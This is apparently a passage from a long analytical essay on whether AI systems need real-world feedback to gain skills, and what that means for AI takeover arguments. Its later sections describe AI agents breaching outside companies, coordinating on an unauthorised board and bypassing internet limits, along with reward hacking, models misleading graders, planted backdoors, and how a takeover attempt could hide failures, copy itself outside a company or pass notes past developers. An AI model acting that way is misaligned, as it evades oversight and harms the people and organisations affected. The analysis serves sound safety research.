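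This protects against memorised answers but not against practice on the same type of game. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public, and compares the model's score with results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common rules before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. These results also don't show how much of Astra's score comes from such practice.

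The very low scores in March, on the other hand, may have understated how well models learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and in these versions people did not need fewer steps than models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise attributes failure on the benchmark more to perception than to planning. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when people gave it a hand-made strategy, so it could evidently read the grid. But the text games suggest that models could already learn simple rules fairly efficiently, and that some of the later rise in scores came from reading the grids better.

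Even if every game was new to Astra, the games are small. People finish most of them in a few minutes, and nothing changes until the player acts. Learning a game takes far fewer facts than learning a trade, and Astra could keep all of those facts in its context. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the view that AI systems need thousands of attempts to learn anything new, but weak evidence about skills that take people months to learn.

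### Signs that the gap has closed

The number of further examples a model needs after pretraining is a better measure of how quickly it learns new skills than the total amount of text in pretraining. Even if pretraining continued to use 50,000 times as much text as a person encounters, the resulting model could learn every new skill as fast as people do. Researchers can measure how many examples a model needs by teaching it skills invented after the model was finished.

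The new skills should vary in how long they take to learn and how unfamiliar they are. One might be a game that takes an hour to learn, another a programming language that takes a week, and a third operating an unusual robot arm by remote control, which Patel says people learn within hours. People and models would get the same manual and the same teacher, and researchers would test them on fresh problems after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples. If the company gave its model extra training during the test, every example and graded attempt in that training would count toward the model's total.

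Suppose people reach 80% after ten examples and the model also needs ten for the game, but 300 for the programming language and 20,000 for the robot arm. The model would then need as few examples as people only for skills that are small or close to what it was trained on. If it needed about ten each time, including for the skills least like anything in its training, Patel's comparison would no longer be much of a guide to what such a system could learn in use.

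Spending on training data is a rougher sign of how many examples models need. If AI companies stopped paying hundreds of experts for each new skill and their models kept gaining skills at the same rate, the models would probably need fewer examples than before. But companies might also stop paying experts because AI systems had begun to write the examples, in which case the models could need just as many.

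## Whether practice on simulated and checkable tasks carries over to the world

A system that needs thousands of attempts to learn a skill can still learn it unobserved if it can practise inside a computer and a program can score its attempts. It is less clear whether a system that practised only on such tasks could become better than people at nearly everything, including work that no program can score.

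### AlphaZero

The classic example of practice inside a computer is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with only the rules of each game and random weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

1. For each position, a neural network gives every legal move a probability, p, and predicts the result of the game, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
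2. A search uses these numbers to explore promising continuations. The moves it explores most are usually better than the network's first choices, so the search produces a better set of probabilities, π.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result, z.
4. Gradient descent moves v towards z and p towards π, by reducing (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty for large weights.

Suppose the network rated a position at +0.2 and then lost the game. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the rating. If the search also spent 80% of its effort on a move the network had given a probability of 50%, training raises that probability towards 80%. The search provides this second kind of correction at every move, so AlphaZero learned far more from a game than it could have from the result alone.

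After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then a leading chess program. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts its practice at about 20 million games to reach superhuman play and 44 million in all. At one game an hour, 44 million games would take a person about 5,000 years without a break. DeepMind needed about nine hours because it had 5,000 specialised chips playing at once.

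Several features of chess helped AlphaZero learn by playing against itself. A simulated game of chess is the same as a real one, so what it learned in practice also held in matches. The rules score every game without error, a loss uses only a little computing time, and an opponent that is a copy of the player improves as the player does. A business negotiation has none of these advantages. A simulated customer might accept offers that a real one would refuse, and a program that practised on it would learn to make those offers.

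DeepMind also had to train a separate network for each game, though it used the same learning method. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that one method can produce superhuman skill wherever there is a perfect simulator, but it gives no reason to expect skill at one task to bring skill at others.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

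Language models can practise in a similar way when a program can check their final answers. Competition problems suit this practice because each has a definite answer. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, credit reinforcement learning with large gains in competition mathematics and programming, where some models have matched or beaten the best human competitors. They report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got every problem right on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest.

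A perfect score shows that a system can become excellent at hard problems in a field that requires no interaction with the world outside the computer. It doesn't show how much of the result came from practice on checkable problems and how much from a larger model or more thinking time. Somebody else also chose the problems, whereas working mathematicians have to decide which questions are worth asking as well as answer them, and no program can reliably score those decisions.

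### Code that passes its tests

Programming has good automatic checks too, but people disagree with them more often. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The research organisation Epoch AI describes most of the bugs as simple. A model reads a description of the bug and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

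Reed's claim that people would reject almost half of these patches comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

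The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as full marks. A model would score 50% if they accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

This isn't a fair measure of what models could do as programmers, as METR itself says. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after reading the maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old.

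Maintainers accepted a larger share of the models' work over time, though that share rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, and METR calls even that difference shaky. The data therefore don't support Reed's reading of the study, which is that a model's test scores can rise without any increase in acceptance.

Maintainers rejected some patches for ignoring a project's conventions, some for breaking code elsewhere, and some for not fixing the bug. An AI developer could catch more of the last two problems with better tests, and could train a model on conventions because GitHub holds many public reviews in which maintainers explain their decisions. So the developer could probably close much of this gap without training the model outside the data centre, but only because programmers have left such good records.

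### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has no comparable supply of records of physical laboratory work. Models score well on written biology tests, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Participants received no training in the procedures and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

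Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that the models were useless.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harm and a large benefit.

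People usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, yet 55% of the group without models and 69% of the group with them managed it. Joining pieces of DNA went much worse. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Part of this failure was computational, since software can compare a planned sequence with the intended one. More practice in a data centre might fix such mistakes, but would do less for a beginner's unsteady hands. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

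The trial is good evidence that written test scores overstated how much mid-2025 models could help beginners. It gives no direct evidence about what an AI system could do with its own robots, because every result depended on what a beginner asked, understood and managed to carry out. It also didn't include trained biologists, who would have been better at spotting bad advice. Nobody appears to have repeated it with 2026 models.

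### An open research question

AI research needs no physical laboratory, and parts of it are easy to score. AI agents have already beaten human experts at narrow tasks such as training a small language model faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no set measure of success, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike those it was built for.

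For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. It then wrote a paper, which researchers who had worked on the original question graded. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven members of the study's team who answered a survey beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents lacked judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

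The agents also received feedback but used it badly. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a grader in reinforcement learning, which would let models practise research judgement. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

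Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the failures were specific to Opus 4.8 or its software. Newer models may do better. It is unclear how much of the progress at AI companies depends on open questions like these, and how much comes from raising a number that a computer can measure.

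### Whether automated researchers could supply the other skills

Many forecasters think these gaps won't last, because AI systems that can do AI research will be able to develop whatever skills they lack. Reed's examples include *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* forecasts systems better than the best humans at every mental task within a year of fully automated coding. In *Situational Awareness*, automated researchers keep improving their algorithms until they can solve robotics. The argument has three steps.

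1. Automated researchers try a great many changes to how models learn, and keep those that raise test scores.
2. The resulting models learn more from each example.
3. The data that already exist, together with simulators that the researchers write, are then enough to teach most other skills.

Reed objects to the first step, because researchers can't score a skill they have no access to. Borrowing from the blogger Scott Alexander, he says that the only informative test of whether a new model is better at running restaurants would be to have it open one. He makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, because an AI company needs this work done and can see how well its own models do it.

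An imperfect test can still be useful, though. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 changes to a model and keep the one with the highest score on a simulated restaurant test. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The expected gain in real skill is then

3.2 × ρ

standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the test and real success, assuming that real skill also follows a bell curve. A correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.6, and a correlation of 0.1 gives only 0.3. If the test has nothing to do with running a restaurant, the gain is zero, although the test score has gone up just as much.

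The researchers could measure ρ only by comparing test scores with real results. About 30 results would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from no correlation. Opening 30 restaurants is expensive but possible, whereas 30 American presidential elections take 120 years. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison, because Goodhart's law suggests that ρ will fall as they select more changes by the same test. Reed therefore seems right that researchers in a completely isolated data centre would lose track of real skill in many fields. But the arithmetic also suggests that in some of these fields occasional contact with the world could be enough, and this would require far less than deploying AI throughout the economy.

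The researchers could also test the second step without any restaurants, by training a model on some of the fields they can score and checking whether it also improves at one they left out. Academic researchers have already run experiments like this on small models.

### What reinforcement learning carries over

Hu and colleagues compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields that the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in others. The models' training varied widely, so the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Practice in mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Practice on questions from less formal fields did help with mathematics and code.

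Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found a similar imbalance. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, and a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences) scored its replies.

| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
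|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

One way to measure transfer is to divide the gain from training elsewhere by the gain from training on the field itself:

share carried over = (A − S) / (B − S)

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 71.6 to 79.8. Training on conversation instead raised it to 79.2, which is 93% of that gain. On the two conversation tests, training on mathematics produced 45% and 71% of the gain from training on conversation.

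Both studies suggest that practice on loosely defined tasks helps with strict ones more than the other way round. This counts against the idea that a system could learn everything from checkable tasks, which are strict. However, a reward model needs people's judgements only once, and can then score millions of attempts inside a data centre. Silver and Sutton illustrated its weakness with a judge who scores cakes by reading the recipes. A reward model estimates whether people would like a piece of advice, not whether the advice would work. Another AI model also graded both conversation tests, so these experiments never measured results in the world.

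Other results are less consistent. Mathematics practice raised the coding score by 24 points in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that such practice often makes models worse at coding. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that the gains carried over to other fields in some models but not in others.

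Apparent transfer can also have a trivial cause. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model practised finding counterexamples to mathematical claims, and its score on a general mathematics test rose from 13% to 65%. Most of the gain came from imitating worked examples, which raised the score to 55%, largely because the model learned to put its answers in the required format. Reinforcement learning then added the last ten points.

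Experiments on agents resemble most jobs more closely, because an agent has to take many steps and deal with the results. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights in one simulated environment at a time. Practice in an online shop raised its success rate there from 34% to 58%, but its success rate on household tasks, which it had not practised, fell from 26% to 11%.

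Realistic practice wasn't necessarily better. A second version of the model started with a success rate of 18% on tasks in a simulated science laboratory. Training on similar tasks in a simulated household lowered this to 10%, while training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, lowered it only to 13%. Liu and colleagues think Sokoban did less damage because it requires longer plans and gives the model more information to sort through at each step.

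They tested part of this explanation by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw during practice. After practising Sokoban with these details, the first version of the model succeeded in 25% of shopping tasks, compared with 15% after ordinary Sokoban practice. This simple change helped, but the model was still worse at shopping than before it had practised Sokoban.

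These results show that transfer is far from automatic, but they are weaker evidence about what the largest companies could achieve. The controlled experiments by Hu, Yin, Liu and their colleagues used models with at most 8 billion weights and mostly trained each one in a single area. Much of the damage to other skills may be ordinary forgetting, which a developer can reduce by mixing many kinds of practice. Amodei's hope for broad transfer depends on training in a wide range of environments, just as GPT-2's broad transfer depended on a wide range of text, and none of these experiments came near that range. The small models may also have improved partly by making better use of what they had already learned. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, most of the improvement in mathematics and code needed only 1,000 prompts, very few for learning a new skill.

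### Leaving whole fields out

A leading AI company could run the same kind of experiment on its best model and measure the results outside the computer. It would start with two copies of one pretrained model, which scores S in each field. One copy would practice on all the games, proofs, programs and simulators that the company or its automated researchers could devise, but would get no real results from the tested fields. Its score after training is A. The other copy would get the same practice plus thousands of real results from those fields, and its score is B.

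The fields should differ in how well a computer can simulate them. They could include repairing private software whose maintainers decide whether to accept each patch, carrying out harmless but unfamiliar laboratory procedures with robot arms, and raising money for a charity from real donors. The company would have to record both copies' first attempts separately and then let them keep learning, because a copy that starts badly but catches up after 20 real attempts has lost little by practising in isolation.

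Suppose the starting model succeeds at 20% of the tasks in each field and the copy with real results reaches 80%. If the isolated copy reached 77% at software repair but only 26% at fundraising, 95% of the gain would have carried over in software repair and 10% in fundraising. If the fundraising share stayed that low in later generations of models, however many simulators they practised in, Reed would be right about such fields. If it rose towards 100%, and the isolated copy also beat experienced fundraisers, a system could become superhuman at that kind of work before dealing with any donors.

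## What the need for feedback changes in arguments about AI takeover

If an AI system could raise money better than experienced fundraisers before it had dealt with any donors, people would see no early failures. Arguments about AI takeover depend on a similar assumption about far more dangerous skills. The premises of a typical argument are as follows.

1. An advanced AI system would have aims that are easier to achieve if it controls the world's resources.
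2. It could perform some decisive feat that put it beyond human control.
3. It could succeed without earlier failures that people would see.
4. People would therefore not correct it, restrict it or switch it off in time.

All four appear in *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. To explain the motive, MIRI compares an advanced system to the chess program Stockfish, which takes pieces because this helps it win, not because it dislikes them. To illustrate the feat, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and make about 200 years of progress a week. MIRI accepts that new technology often needs tests, and that these would not run 10,000 times faster. It also expects the system to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it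 can win.

A need for practice does not affect whether an AI system has a motive to take over. It may delay the decisive feat, but the system could still learn to perform it. The need for practice most weakens the premise that the system could succeed without visible failures. How much it weakens that premise depends on how many failures occur and how often people notice them.

| Failures before success | Chance that all go unnoticed, if people notice 1% | If people notice 5% |
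|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

Sample efficiency matters so much because a system that learns from three failures will probably escape notice either way. The table also treats each failure as a separate chance of discovery, but if all the practice happens on a closed network that nobody watches, even 100 failures may go unnoticed.

### One critical try for humans

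MIRI argues that humans can't learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error. Developers get today's models to behave by trying things until something works, but they can't do that if one of the failures kills everyone. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the point at length because he thinks many safety researchers have misheard it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

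One of his examples is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment on Earth. It lost contact with the probe 330 days after launch, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could have exactly reproduced eleven months in those conditions.

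Yudkowsky doesn't deny that NASA learned from earlier probes, or that people can learn from weaker AI systems. But he claims that these lessons have to carry over to a situation people can't safely test, in which a system could take control. In his comparison, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

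Most of the critics who reply under the essay accept that at some point nobody could undo a mistake, but they disagree with its author about how much of what people learn before then will still apply. Sam Marks, a safety researcher whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky comes up in the discussion, thinks that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can lower that chance substantially. Suppose there are five such levels, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Humanity has a 59% chance of getting through all five. If preparation halves the risk at every level, that rises to 77%. Another commenter, citing research on forecasting, argues that people can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who expects a sudden break with the past needs to give a specific reason.

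Yudkowsky's examples show that expert preparation sometimes fails, but they don't show how often it would fail for a new kind of AI system. He is still right that people can learn a great deal before a critical try and not have learned enough.

### One critical try for the AI system

If an AI system tries to take control and fails, people will probably switch it off. It can't rehearse the whole plan, since a realistic rehearsal would be an attempt. It has to predict how governments, companies and other AI systems would react to something none of them has faced, based on situations in which it wasn't trying to defeat them.

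MIRI replies that a very fast thinker can plan instead of testing. Every test is slow compared with its thoughts, so it "can afford to treat everything like a space probe", with careful planning and simulations that take few resources. But Yudkowsky's essay uses a space probe as its example of a project that fails despite careful planning. A superintelligence would probably plan far better than NASA, but the leaking valve was the kind of small physical detail that planners can miss if nobody has measured it.

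The two sides are still in unequal positions. The AI system can choose when to act. A human failure would be permanent by definition, whereas a failed takeover might eliminate only one system, or one generation of systems, and leave others to try later. Many attempts that are each unlikely to succeed can add up to a large chance that one does, but people would probably learn from the failures, since a failed takeover would be hard to ignore.

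The first system to act is also likely to be one that has overestimated its chances. Suppose 100 rival systems each need five years to prepare, and that their estimates of this time are right on average, with a typical error of one year. The lowest of 100 such estimates is usually about two and a half years, so the first system to act would be only half prepared. With three rivals, the first attempt would come after a little over four years. Copies of one model would count as a single rival, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

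It therefore matters whether AI systems act alone or together. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* contrasts a plot in which all copies of a model turn on people at once with one person's copy going rogue by itself. It considers the second all but certain unless something changes. An early, clumsy attempt seems more likely to come from a lone copy. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, thinks people can avoid ever facing an AI system that could take over without help from other AI systems, though they would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system. He thinks some other kinds of critical try are harder to avoid while companies deploy superhuman agents throughout the economy.

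### How a system could avoid relying on one try

A system that isn't ready to take over can wait. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects people to treat each quiet year as evidence that nothing will happen, and to become less careful. But waiting is also risky for the system. Companies replaced their leading models every few months in 2026, and at that pace a five-year plan would have to survive well over a dozen replacements. Each successor might have different aims, so the plan could end unless the original had already copied itself outside the company.

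The system could also practise parts of the plan in ordinary work. Companies want AI systems to write software, find security flaws, manage accounts and persuade customers. The same commenter expects millions of people to give such systems access to their email and bank accounts. Failures in this work attract little attention because human workers fail at it too, so a system's failed attempts to talk people out of their money would look like ordinary failed sales.

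This reply is strong for single skills but weaker for the plan as a whole, for a reason Yudkowsky gives in a different context. A company can make many attempts at a good athletic shoe, but it usually gets only one at becoming a successful business. Small risks add up over a takeover plan, as in any long plan, and some failures appear only when the steps interact, as when a bank freezes an account because the victim of an earlier step has complained.

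Many copies that pooled their experience, as Patel imagines, could also learn far faster than a single copy. At present the developer usually does the pooling, so it has a chance to see what the copies have been practising. Copies that passed notes to each other would not need the developer to pool their experience.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, partly because it could run experiments on them quickly. Missing measurements would also cause the most trouble in these areas. A system that sought control through money, hacking and persuasion might need no new science and would avoid that problem, but it still couldn't fully predict how people would react.

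An AI takeover might not need a decisive feat. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI systems will eventually be in a position to disempower humanity unless people deliberately change how they deploy them. If companies and governments keep handing over work to these systems, the systems will gain both practice and power by doing it.

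This possibility makes Reed's argument less reassuring than he suggests. If he is right that most skills come only through deployment, a system with the skills for a takeover would probably also be running a large part of the economy. People would have seen it make many mistakes by then, but they would depend on it, and switching it off would be expensive.

### Assuming the worst on purpose

Static threat models can be used to test safeguards rather than to make forecasts. Engineers who test a safe assume that the burglar is skilled and check whether the door holds, without asking how the burglar learned to open safes. A developer can likewise assume that its model is hostile and highly skilled, then ask whether its safeguards would contain the model.

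This is sound when someone claims that a safeguard will hold, or when a precaution is cheap compared with what it protects. Suppose a failure would cost $100 billion. A precaution that costs $10 million and reliably prevents the failure is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000, so the developer hardly needs to know how the model learns. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the chance must be above 10%, so it matters a great deal whether the model could succeed without practice.

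A worst-case assumption misleads when people treat it as an estimate of what is likely. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively and soon. Justifying such a number requires explaining how a system would get its abilities, not just assuming that it can do anything. Drastic measures can also do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* warns that measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. It recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. MIRI would answer that resilience doesn't help against extinction, so the disagreement depends on how likely the worst case is.

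The assumption can also lead people to choose the wrong precautions. Monitoring laboratories might be the best defence available against a system that needed 30 rounds of experiments to develop a weapon. It would achieve little against a system that could design the weapon on paper and get every step right, because one harmless-looking order might be enough. People who plan only for the flawless system could therefore neglect laboratory monitoring.

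### How long discovery took in 2026

Critics of static threat models themselves assume that people will notice and correct an AI system's failures. Several incidents in 2026 tested this assumption.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

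On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest test to April. Anthropic could therefore have taken up to almost four months to discover the breaches, though it may have known for some time before it told the public.

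These failures led to corrections. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. But on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused much of its other work with its most capable models.

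The incidents support the critics' expectation that AI systems will fail visibly before they manage anything decisive, but they give less support to the hope that people will notice quickly. An attack by 700 agents on a well-known company is a conspicuous failure, yet the developer took more than a week to trace it. In nine days, 1,200 agents running continuously would accumulate almost 30 years of running time. A system that was trying to stay hidden would presumably be harder to catch, and the published cases don't show how many others remain undetected.

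### Mistakes by very capable systems

A need for practice also creates a danger that takeover arguments usually leave out. If a powerful system keeps attempting things it can't yet do reliably (the incompetence gap), some of its failures could be enormous. In the comments on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, juggins, who fears a fatal accident of this kind, doesn't expect people to recognise a superintelligence's errors. One commenter says the first human-level system may be a good engineer but a bad strategist, and might build a more capable successor whose aims conflict with its own. But the same commenter expects mistakes almost to disappear once systems are intelligent enough.

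An AI system's errors could do more harm even if they become rarer. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and people respond by giving it decisions with 100 times as much at stake. The expected harm per decision then rises tenfold.

juggins thinks a system that knew it might destroy itself by accident could become reluctant to do some of what people ask. This would help only where the system could foresee the accident and where the accident threatened something it cared about.

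### Systems that change after their tests

A system that kept learning after release would gradually become different from the version that passed its developer's safety tests. If each of 10,000 customers had a copy that learned from that customer's work, the developer would have 10,000 models to test instead of one. If they learned every day, the results of a two-week test would always be two weeks out of date.

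Such a system could become more capable than it was when tested. A developer might release it because it had failed at some dangerous task, and it might then learn the missing step while in use. Its aims could change too, much as repeated fine-tuning eroded safety training in a study that Hou and colleagues survey. If each update has a 99.9% chance of leaving the system's aims intact, the chance that 1,000 updates all do so is about 37%. With an update every five hours, as often as Cursor tests new versions of its programming model, the system would reach 1,000 updates in about seven months.

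A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay extends the worry to later generations of AI systems. The commenter thinks it is much easier to build an AI system that cares about people than one whose successors never make a mistake in passing that care on to the systems they build.

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* examines where a continual learner's aims would come from. Byrnes wrote it in response to Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards that users can adjust. He argues that a capable enough agent would find unintended ways to obtain such a reward, including by manipulating the user. Fixed weights don't rule this out, but they limit how much an agent can learn about manipulation after its tests. The user's complaints can correct the agent only as long as the agent doesn't control whether the user complains.

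The developer could run automatic tests after each update and go back to an earlier version if a test failed. But these tests catch only the problems they measure, and an update can also damage the means of correcting it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a lander NASA had operated on Mars for six years. In 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its battery, which overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They could no longer contact the lander to undo the change.

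### Feedback that rewards looking good

More feedback may not help if it teaches a system the wrong lesson. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of work, using scores from human graders.

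1. Graders have false beliefs and miss things. Whenever they would prefer a false answer to a true one, an honest model scores lower than a model that gives them the answer they like.
2. Training therefore favours a model that works out what will score well and does that. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
3. If graders catch a trick and punish it, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to use tricks only when nobody will catch it.
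4. Copies of Alex eventually do so much of the research that people can no longer follow it. Seizing control of the scoring could then bring Alex more reward than pleasing the graders.

Punishing a model for cheating may not make it honest. Suppose a trick gains one point if it goes unnoticed and loses five if a grader spots it. The trick then raises the model's expected score whenever the chance of discovery is below one in six. A model that learns this rule perfectly will behave well in every closely supervised task and cheat in the others.

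Cotra's conclusion depends on her assumption that companies race ahead and take only fairly obvious safety measures. Her argument also can't rule out that training might give Alex honest habits that score well most of the time, without making it care about the score itself.

Later evidence supports the early steps better than the last one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and asked people to judge their answers under a time limit. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they became more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

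MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model given secret instructions in training could keep them hidden during evaluations. Because researchers had planted the instructions, the experiment shows that tests can miss a hidden aim, but not that ordinary training produces one. The July 2026 attack is closer to what Cotra described. The agents broke into another company, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That is still far from trying to control the people who set the score.

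Developers can also reduce cheating once they know about it. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 sometimes wrote code that passed tests without solving the problem, and reported that its Claude 4 models did this much less. This could mean that the newer models cheat less or that they hide it better. To find out which, researchers would need tests that a model can't distinguish from unsupervised work. Such tests will be harder to design as models get better at recognising them.

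### Whether policy should focus on AI inside companies

Because Reed believes that skill requires practice in the world, he thinks the growing attention to internal deployment (the use of AI systems inside the companies that build them) "may well be misplaced". If a data centre can't produce general superintelligence by itself, the next advances will come from selling AI to customers and learning from the results. Organisations with detailed records of real work would then have far more power than they realise. Reed thinks this could matter especially for Europe, which has a lot of science and industry but little chance of building superintelligence. He also suggests that AI companies may take over whole industries one at a time to get the data they need, and that people should start asking when this would be desirable.

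The case for watching internal use doesn't depend on general superintelligence, however. Reed exempts coding from his claim that AI systems need outside customers to learn from, and hacking is closely related to coding. A system in a data centre could become superhuman at hacking and remain a poor negotiator. Companies also have a reason to keep their best systems to themselves, since using them to speed up research could widen their lead over competitors. Outsiders would then know least about the most capable systems. The incidents of 2026 are further evidence against Reed's conclusion, because the agents involved were in tests or training rather than in products customers were using.

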